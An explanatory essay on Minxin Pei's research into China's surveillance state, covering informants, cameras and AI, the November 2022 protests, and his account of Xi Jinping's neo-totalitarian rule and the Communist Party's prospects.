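The last row is hypothetical. The Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6 per cent of East Germany's population. The same share of China's population would be 8.4 million people (about 8.5 million in another of Pei's interviews), more than four times the size of China's entire uniformed police force. Relative to population, China has far fewer full-time staff than the Stasi had, but a similar number of informants. Pei puts the number of Stasi informants at about 190,000, or just over 1 per cent of the population.

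In interviews, Pei has given different minimums for the number of people on the watch lists. The figure of 7.3 million, or 0.52 per cent of the population, comes from his interview in China Leadership Monitor. But Rachel Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, gives his range as 0.76 to 0.91 per cent, which would make the minimum 10.6 million. The higher figure fits better with what he told Behuniak, that the police list covers about 35 people in 10,000 and the other list is 15 to 50 per cent longer, for a total of 10.5 to 12.3 million. That total counts some people twice, however, because Falun Gong members can be on both lists. He also told WBUR that the state watches about 15 million people, more than in any other range he has given.

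### Where the numbers come from

Pei spent six years collecting the data, almost all of it from open sources. China has nearly 3,000 county-level governments. Most publish yearbooks that report their achievements, including those of the police, and some disclose more than they should. He also used police gazettes, which are official histories of local forces. He found many of the yearbooks and gazettes in a Hong Kong library. Leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents added detail on how surveillance works in practice and how people experience it.

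These sources are good evidence that the programmes exist and that many places run them in similar ways. The national totals are weaker evidence because Pei projected them from the counties that happened to publish figures. The Shaanxi series ends in 2003, and he does not know whether the number of informants has grown or shrunk since. Local officials also have a reason to exaggerate, as Pei warned when he wrote about the grids.

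Perry notes that Martin Dimitrov, in his 2022 book comparing China with communist Bulgaria, also found that informants and other labour-intensive methods mattered more than new technology. She thinks the close match between his book and Pei's makes both more credible.

### People or machines

The party added technology in three stages. The Golden Shield project, which began in the late 1990s, gave the police a secure network and national databases. Skynet put cameras and sensors in cities starting in about 2005. Sharp Eyes, launched in 2016, upgraded parts of Skynet with facial recognition and extended the cameras to the countryside. The police operate Skynet, while local political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes.

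Pei gives four reasons why people still matter more than technology. First, technology has blind spots. Cameras cover public places, and no sensor can detect what a suspect is thinking, so the police need someone who can talk to him. Second, technology is easy to evade. A mask defeats facial recognition, and when Pei wrapped his iPhone in aluminium foil and called it, it did not ring. Third, cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and networks need repairs and upgrades that indebted local governments may struggle to afford. Fourth, somebody has to act on the information, and "you cannot send a robot to do the job," as Pei told Democracy Paradox in 2024. If a person on a watch list turns off his phone before the legislature meets, for example, officials have to go and knock on his door.

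History partly supports Pei. In the 1980s local police did not have cameras to photograph crime scenes, and advanced surveillance technology arrived only around 2009. By then the party had gone two decades without another Tiananmen. Human labour was therefore enough for a long time, but that does not prove it still contributes more than technology does.

Pei told Rachel Cheung that technology makes the Chinese system "much more powerful and effective than the Stasi", which could not learn from a person's phone that he had arrived in another city. He has also said that China's system would be better organised and cheaper than East Germany's even without the technology. The two statements are compatible, but the first gives technology a large role. If informants make up about the same share of the population in China as they did in East Germany, much of China's advantage in knowing where people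 are must come from technology.

Pei also admits that outsiders know little about how the surveillance technology works. They can see the cameras and sometimes read the purchase records, but the technical details are secret, and so is the way the police combine the data with informants' reports. He has figures for informants but almost none for what the technology achieves, so his ranking of the two can only be provisional.

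### The protests of November 2022

In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid lockdowns. The protests surprised the party, even though it had just spent almost three years tracking the population through health codes on mobile phones and using grid attendants to enforce quarantine.

Pei's main explanation is that the system watches known threats, and the protesters, many of them young women, were not on its lists. It also helped that the protests broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that local leaders waited for instructions from Beijing. Once the police reacted, they crushed the protests within 48 hours. Many protesters had hidden their faces but brought their phones, and the police used location data to identify them and then visited them.

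Olivia Cheung, who reviewed *The Sentinel State* for *Pacific Affairs*, accepts that the system is highly effective overall, but she concludes from these events that surveillance may not be enough to control people when the government is failing them badly. The party had recently expanded grid management to cover every home, and resentment of the lockdowns was widespread. Pei similarly warns in the book that effective surveillance may lead the party to neglect greater threats.

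The episode fits poorly with Pei's view that people matter more than machines in surveillance. Nearly all the informants' reports are about the public mood, so they should have picked up the anger, and perhaps they did. Pei thinks the people around Xi did not want to tell him how bad things were. If so, the failure was at the top. But phone data identified protesters whom nobody had listed, and the police used it for reactive repression after prevention had failed.

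### Does AI reduce protest?

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police forces bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest.

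That makes the effect of AI hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which governments do not control. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI.

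An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, though, with a margin of error from roughly zero to about half.

The result for cameras gives Pei some support, because it suggests that hardware does little by itself. But a year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. AI was replacing some of the labour that he considers essential, though Beraja and colleagues did not count informants. They also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI "(yet)". Their data stop before the 2022 protests and before Chinese agencies began to use large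 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe that newer stage in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. AI now does much of the online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. From more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they found that companies still need human reviewers for political and cultural judgement, but they expect better technology to reduce that need. They also found AI in policing, courts and prisons. The government is paying for language models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which most commercial models handle poorly. The report documents what agencies are buying and why, but its evidence cannot establish whether people protest less as a result.

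These uses matter for Pei's argument because most informants monitor the public mood, and software that scans millions of posts can do much of that work. It is much less useful for getting close to a suspect or stopping a petitioner from boarding a train to Beijing.

The state has also tried to find threats that are not on any list. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links identity cards to people's physical features and looks for behaviour that might signal instability. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), the authorities sometimes act on the system's uncertain predictions. Pei regards the repression in Xinjiang as an abuse that defeats the purpose of surveillance, which is to deter people without using mass force.

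Since the book came out, Pei has stressed diminishing returns when commenting on technology. In *China's Sentinel State*, in October 2024, Parete asked him about a planned national identity number for internet users. Pei guessed that the party already controlled 95 to 97 per cent of online activity and thought capturing the rest would take more effort than it was worth. He still believed that surveillance works best when it combines people and technology.

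### Why the system is hard to export

Pei wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024 that informers had done more than "cameras or artificial intelligence" to let Beijing suppress dissent, and that other countries could not import informers. He expects foreign governments that buy Chinese cameras and software, which are cheap and well tested, to improve their surveillance. But the purchase would not give them a party with cells in every university and large company, or the power over jobs and licences that makes people agree to inform. Most military and personal dictatorships are too poorly organised to build these.

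Ryan and colleagues call China the world's biggest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms became three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Both claims are consistent with Pei's argument, since he never denied that the hardware sells or that it works. His argument would weaken if AI took over more of the informants' work, because a foreign government could then buy technology to do some of what it now has to organise people to do.

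Pei sees few good options for Washington. American companies cannot match Chinese prices, and selling surveillance systems to dictators would meet strong opposition at home. Sanctions on the Chinese manufacturers might work for a while, but China now develops and makes most of the technology itself. Pei told Kuo that the best response was to inform people in the importing countries about what their governments were buying, since only strong public opposition there could make a real difference.

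## Whether China is totalitarian again, and how long the party will last

The surveillance that protects the CCP from the public does not protect it from its own leader. In *The Broken China Dream*, published in December 2025, Pei argues that Xi Jinping has brought back totalitarian rule and that Deng Xiaoping's strategy made this possible. He calls it neo-totalitarian rule because Xi revived Mao's practices through institutions that had survived since Mao's time.

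### Six marks of totalitarian rule

Journalists often use "totalitarian" to mean very cruel, which annoys Pei. He told Democracy Paradox in March 2026 that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was a brutal dictatorship but not a totalitarian one, because the word describes how a regime is organised. He listed six features of totalitarian regimes and said that China today has "at least four or five" of them. He did not say which, but his other remarks suggest where China stands on each.

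| Mark | China under Xi, by Pei's account |
|---|---|
| A Leninist party that controls the state, the army and the security forces | Never went away |
| An ideology that promises a perfect future, claims to be scientific and guides policy | Xi promotes it, but the party is "completely secular" |
| Systematic terror | Constant purges and mass internment in Xinjiang, but few killings |
| A totalitarian leader with a personality cult | Restored |
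| A controlled economy | Xi is attempting to restore state control |
| Total control of information | Tight censorship, covering perhaps 95 to 97 per cent of online activity |

China clearly has the party, the leader and the controlled information. To reach four, Pei has to count at least one mark that he himself has qualified. Terror is the best candidate. In 2024 he told Rachel Cheung that fear keeps the party in line as it did under Mao, though the usual charge is now corruption rather than "revisionism", or disloyalty to communist doctrine. But this is fear among officials, and outside Xinjiang the party maintains its surveillance system largely to avoid mass violence against the public.

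Mussolini called his rule totalitarian, but by Pei's test it was only semi-totalitarian, because Mussolini had no party organised throughout Italian society to carry out his policies.

Most dictatorships are authoritarian and lack such a party or an ideology that claims to explain everything. The political scientist Juan Linz classed countries such as the Soviet Union after Stalin as post-totalitarian. The party and its economic controls remained, but mass terror had stopped, belief in the ideology had faded and no all-powerful leader had replaced the old one. Linz thought of this as exhaustion, while Pei describes it as keeping the institutions of totalitarianism but suspending its practices, so a later leader can resume those practices.

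The distinction matters for what might follow Xi. Pei explained why in *Transition in China?* (2016), a *Journal of Democracy* article that also appeared in Portuguese as *Transição na China?* (2017). Spain, Brazil, Mexico and Taiwan all moved from authoritarian rule to democracy through reform. They already had limited elections and somewhat independent churches, business groups or unions. Their governments could also keep working after the ruling party withdrew. In China the party fills the key posts in the bureaucracy, the army, the courts and state firms, so its withdrawal would disable the state.

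Pei concluded that no totalitarian or post-totalitarian regime had ever reformed itself into a democracy. This conclusion depends partly on how he classified the cases. He used a list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had counted Hungary and Bulgaria as transitions by reform, but Pei moved both into a mixed category of reform and revolution.

He still called China post-totalitarian in that article. In January 2020 Pei wrote of "hard authoritarianism" in a piece whose title referred to neo-Stalinism, and he also uses Stalin's name in the new book. Richard McGregor, a former Beijing bureau chief of the *Financial Times*, objects to the use of Stalin's name in his review for the Lowy Institute, also called *The Broken China Dream*. Xi has cracked down on entrepreneurs, but China still has private companies of a kind that didn't exist in Stalin's economy. They lead in electric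 cars and batteries, and the AI company DeepSeek rose largely on its own.

This is a good objection to "neo-Stalinism". It weakens Pei's broader claim less, because a controlled economy is only one of his six marks and he says Xi has merely attempted it. McGregor also grants that the state can close any private company at any time. Pei's example is Ant Group, the financial arm of the online retailer Alibaba, whose stock-market listing Xi personally stopped. Chinese entrepreneurs own their companies and compete hard, but the law does not protect them from Xi's decisions.

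### From Deng to Xi

Pei begins his causal argument with a lost opportunity in the 1980s, when two liberals, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, ran the party's daily affairs. They served under Deng, who wanted capitalism under one-party rule, and Chen Yun, who wanted to return to the planned economy of the 1950s. Pei thinks China came closest to political reform in 1987. Conservatives brought down Hu that January, but by the end of the year Zhao was party chief and had Deng's approval for a programme of political reform. The Central Committee did not approve it. Pei puts the chance that China would have taken this path at less than half.

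The Tiananmen crackdown removed the liberals from the leadership. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, which discredited Chen's side, and three weeks later Deng began a tour of southern China to restart market reform. The party now agreed that only capitalism could save it. By Pei's round figures, foreign direct investment totaled $10 billion in the 1980s and rose to about $50 billion a year in the 1990s.

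Deng also wanted to prevent another Mao. In a 1980 speech he attacked lifelong tenure, personality cults and the concentration of power in one leader. He introduced rules on term limits and collective leadership, but Pei calls the arrangement "a house of cards". Pei explained in China Leadership Monitor that the rules were deliberately vague and did not apply to Deng or the other veterans, and that nobody had the power to enforce them. Independent courts, a free press or civic groups could have enforced them, but Deng would not allow anything that limited the party.

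According to the publisher's summary of *The Broken China Dream*, only a balance between rival factions kept a totalitarian leader from emerging in the two decades after 1989. That balance was gone by 2012. Jiang Zemin was in his eighties, and Hu Jintao gave up all his posts, so Xi became the first leader since Mao to take over the party, the state and the army together.

Corruption gave him a weapon. Growth under officials whom nobody could check had enriched most senior leaders and their families, so an honest investigation could bring down almost any rival. Pei describes what Xi did with this advantage as a sequence:

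1. He used an anti-corruption campaign under Wang Qishan, his ruthless right-hand man, to remove his rivals.
2. He tightened control of society, starting with social media.
3. He had the party name him its "core" leader in 2016, and two years later the legislature removed the presidential term limit.
4. He interned Muslims in Xinjiang on a mass scale, suppressed opposition in Hong Kong and, in 2021, turned on private business.

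Hitler needed about a year to build a totalitarian regime and Mao about three. Xi took longer because he came to power through an orderly succession rather than a revolution, but he did not have to build the institutions. As the sociologist Massimo Introvigne points out in a favourable review, the party had repurposed the institutions of Maoism and never dismantled them.

Pei therefore sees Deng and Xi as more alike than most people do. Both wanted the party to rule forever and China to be a great power. Deng was more flexible, set broad goals and let capable people pursue them, while Xi manages everything himself. Pei thinks Deng was much more successful as a leader, and he concludes from the comparison that dictatorships, paradoxically, do best when they lack a real dictator.

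### Was a strongman likely?

Pei traces Xi's rule back to Deng, and neither McGregor nor Introvigne disputes this. The claim still needs testing, because an outcome can look likely in hindsight even if it wasn't.

Pei says Xi came to power by accident. In 1997 Xi came last on the list of alternate members of the Central Committee, and he became a candidate for the top job only after a factional fight brought down the party chief of Shanghai in 2006. Cai Xia, who used to teach at the Central Party School, puts less weight on luck. In Foreign Affairs in 2022, she attributed Xi's rise to the connections of his father, a revolutionary leader. Xi's mother once wrote to the party chief of Hebei province asking him to help her son's career.

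Pei thinks, however, that a leader *like* Xi was "a highly likely outcome", because nobody wins power in a Leninist party by being nice and following the rules. He thinks that if Xi had lost, the winner might have been Bo Xilai, the equally ruthless party chief of Chongqing, who is now in prison. But he also says that Li Keqiang could have become leader if the party had not picked Xi in 2007, and that Li would have been "another Hu Jintao". If choosing Li could have produced another weak leader, a strongman was not highly likely in 2012. Pei even calls Hu a normal product of the system, like Leonid Brezhnev in the Soviet Union.

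Soviet history also counts against him. The Soviet Union kept its Leninist party for 38 years after Stalin's death without producing another Stalin, and in 1964 the leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev. Pei could answer that Soviet leaders had far less money to steal, which gave their rivals less to use against them. His argument is stronger as a claim about the long run. Where nobody can enforce the limits on a leader, each succession carries some risk of producing a strongman, and that risk adds up over many successions. This fits his phrase "an accident waiting to happen", from his China Leadership Monitor interview.

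Deng's choices also do not explain everything, even in Pei's account. They made a strongman possible, but Deng's successors still had chances to stop one. Pei thinks that without the events of 1989, China would have had fairly liberal leaders throughout. On *The Broken China Dream*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, he discussed moments when the party's attempts to strengthen collective leadership helped prepare the way for Xi's seizure of power.

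### What Pei expected in the 1990s

Pei once thought Deng's rules would hold. He was hopeful about China in the 1990s, as the title of his 1995 article, *Creeping Democratization in China*, shows. In *Undemocratic Capitalism*, published in The National Interest, a critic placed him among the scholars whose work supported President Clinton's policy of engagement.

His fullest account of that period is *Is China Democratizing?* (Pei 1998), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. In it, he praised the retirement ages and two-term limits that Deng had introduced from 1982. The average age of ministers and vice ministers soon fell from 64 to 58, and the share who had been to college rose from 37 to 52 per cent. Pei thought the system would probably prevent "the emergence of personal fiefdoms". He also wrote that the "princelings", the children of the revolutionary leaders, had disappeared as a political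 force, but Xi and Bo, the strongest personalities of the next generation, were both princelings.

Pei expected the courts to keep growing as a rival to the party. Lawsuits against the government had risen by 12,483 per cent in ten years, and in March 1997 two-fifths of the legislature's deputies had voted against the chief prosecutor's annual report. Meanwhile the party looked weak. A 1995 survey of 2,500 private firms in Zhejiang province found party cells in fewer than 1 per cent. He did not foresee that the party would rebuild its organisation in private companies and keep the courts under the control of its committees.

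He was right about democracy, though. He gave no date for it and wrote that China's leaders would keep resisting it until they felt secure. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Democratic China?* summarised a symposium held that same month, in which the historian Arthur Waldron made the bolder prediction that communist rule would end within ten years.

In *Minxin Pei on the Future of Communist Rule in China* (The New York Times, 2016), Pei said he had been optimistic in 1994 that economic reform would loosen the party's grip. He called this assumption "too simplistic", because he had not expected economic success to strengthen the party for so long.

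### Twilight and transition

By then he had become one of the best-known forecasters of the party's decline. In June 2011 he wrote in *Great Party, but Where's the Communism?* that he expected party rule to become "increasingly unsustainable" as growth slowed (Pei, 2011). In March 2015 the China scholar David Shambaugh announced that the "endgame" of communist rule had begun (Levine, 2015, *Is China Cracking Up*). Pei published his own long article that November.

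In *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (The American Interest, 2015), Pei argued that the party had survived since 1989 on elite unity, economic growth, middle-class support and a cautious foreign policy, but that all four had collapsed or become hollow. Xi had broken an unwritten promise of safety for top leaders by having Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, jailed for life. Growth needed ever more investment, which had reached 47 per cent of GDP. Pei thought the party would have to democratise, as Taiwan and South Korea had done, or rely on repression and nationalism, which would hasten its end, though he did not predict when that would come.

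The following March, Pei told The New York Times that by 2030 autocracy in China would be "far more difficult, if not impossible" to maintain. He also said that no autocratic regime had lasted more than 74 years, the lifespan of the Soviet Union, and that the CCP would have ruled for 81 years by 2030.

In *Transition in China?* he supported this with income data. China's income per head in 2014 was about 30 per cent above the median for 26 other countries in the year each began to leave authoritarian rule. Among the 18 autocracies and semi-autocracies richer than China, only Singapore, Belarus and Thailand did not depend on oil.

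The comparison is suggestive but weak, because all 26 countries had a transition, so it doesn't show how many dictatorships survived at the same income level. Pei also argued in the same article that most lessons from authoritarian countries might not apply to a party-state like China's.

He then considered how one-party rule might end. He thought reform was unlikely because Xi opposed it, and revolution was unlikely because no home-grown one-party regime had ever fallen to a classic uprising. The most likely route, he thought, was "refolution", the historian Timothy Garton Ash's word for a limited reform that turns into a revolution, as in the Soviet Union. This is close to the societal takeover Pei described in his first book. According to the article's abstract, "regime breakdown will occur", but in the text Pei wrote more cautiously that a transition within about fifteen years was much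 more likely than most people thought.

Pei told The New York Times that he could imagine this happening in the mid-2020s, when a desperate party might gamble on political reform. As of December 2026 there is no sign of it. The party passed the Soviet record in late 2023, and North Korea, founded a year before the People's Republic, had already passed it. The 2030 date has not yet arrived, but the forecast depended on Xi leaving after two terms, and he took a third as party leader in October 2022. Pei had assumed that a successor, under great pressure to stop the party's decline, might open the system.

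### *China's Coming Upheaval*

Pei made his most pessimistic statement about the party in a Project Syndicate column published shortly before China's national day, apparently in 2019. He wrote that the unravelling of party rule was "closer than at any time since the end of the Mao era". The following spring, *Foreign Affairs* published his *China's Coming Upheaval: Competition, the Coronavirus, and the Weakness of Xi Jinping* (2020).

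Its forecast was more guarded than its title. Pei wrote that the party was "still far from dead" and could conceivably keep power unless it lost a war with the United States. But he expected rivalry with Washington and a weak economy to wear down its support, and he thought it would probably "unravel by fits and starts". He considered a palace coup unlikely, because Xi's loyalists controlled the army and the Central Committee, and he did not expect mass protests to split the leadership. He thought radical change was most likely to come from a succession struggle if Xi died or became too ill to rule. He gave no date for any of this.

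Pei's doubts about a coup or a split at the top have proved correct so far. The protests of November 2022 did not split the leadership, and nobody has removed Xi. But Pei also thought that further mistakes would embolden Xi's rivals Li Keqiang, Wang Yang and Hu Chunhua. Instead, at the 2022 party congress, nearly three years into the pandemic, Li and Wang left the Central Committee and Hu lost his seat on the Politburo.

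Pei also misjudged the pandemic at first. He treated the bungled response in Wuhan as proof that party rule was "far more brittle than many believed". Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote in *The Coming Post-Covid Anarchy* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that some in Washington had celebrated the party's troubles that January and February, but China then recovered while the virus spread through the West. By June, Pei acknowledged in *How Has the Coronavirus Crisis Affected Xi's Power* (2020) that the party-state had contained the outbreak quickly, largely because of its formidable power to mobilise.

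### The case for resilience

Many scholars have given the party better odds of survival than Pei has. Andrew Nathan's article "Authoritarian Resilience" (2003) gave their view its name. Supporters of this view credited the party with orderly successions, promotion on merit and an ability to learn and to respond to public demands. The economist Albert Keidel, a critic of Pei's second book, saw an "agile, energetic government" where Pei saw decay. Pei (2006) answered him and other critics in *Long March to Nowhere*. Herscovitch (2015), an analyst in Beijing who thanked Pei for comments on his draft, thought the party could reform enough to reduce discontent without allowing any challenge to its power. The political scientist Edward Friedman called China "an authoritarian success story" (quoted in China Digital Times).

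Some of them became less certain. Nathan wrote in 2013 that more observers than at any time since 1989 thought the regime's resilience was nearing its limits. Shambaugh, who had earlier stressed the party's ability to adapt, made his "endgame" forecast in 2015.

Both sides were partly wrong. The resilience scholars counted rules of succession among the party's main strengths, and Xi discarded those rules, as one would expect from Pei's argument about enforcement. But Pei thought that losing collective leadership would bring the party close to collapse, and that has not happened in more than a decade of one-man rule. His research on surveillance helps explain why. In 2015 he treated repression as a costly last resort, whereas *The Sentinel State* describes a system of prevention that is fairly cheap and usually works.

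He has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. *Anticipating Autocracies*, a March 2026 podcast from Review of Democracy, presents his new book as an account of how reform produced a "resilient, adaptive form of authoritarianism". Their remaining disagreement is about whether that resilience can survive Xi.

### A decline without a date

In March 2024 Rachel Cheung asked Pei how long the tightening of control could go on. He called it a great question "that nobody can answer". He said there were no scientific rules to follow, because everyone had expected North Korea to collapse thirty years earlier and it was still there. This answer was much less definite than his 74-year limit of 2016. He was sure only that the party's good times were over. He thought that if the share of the population the state needed to watch rose from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the surveillance system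 might not cope, and the party would use harsher methods.

Two years later he was more definite about the direction, but still not about the timing. He told Democracy Paradox that China's decline "has already begun", because the economy had not recovered from the pandemic. He accepted that China was doing well in AI and electric cars but doubted that these industries could bring back broad growth. He also said that Xi's attempt to revive totalitarianism would fail, since hardly anyone in the party believes the ideology and constant purges are exhausting. Xi cannot change course without admitting he was wrong. McGregor is not convinced that Xi is failing, especially when he compares Xi's record with Donald Trump's America.

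Pei's 2026 forecast is harder to test than his 2016 forecast because he set no deadline and Xi's project could fail while the party stays in power. He also accepts that China has a dynamic private sector, skilled people and close ties to the world economy, so a better government could reverse the decline.

Pei expects the next big change after Xi, who turned 73 in June 2026. He believes that flawed systems swing from one extreme to the other, and that the party accepted Deng's reforms only because the Cultural Revolution had been such a disaster. He thinks that the more damage Xi does, the more likely China is to open up after him.
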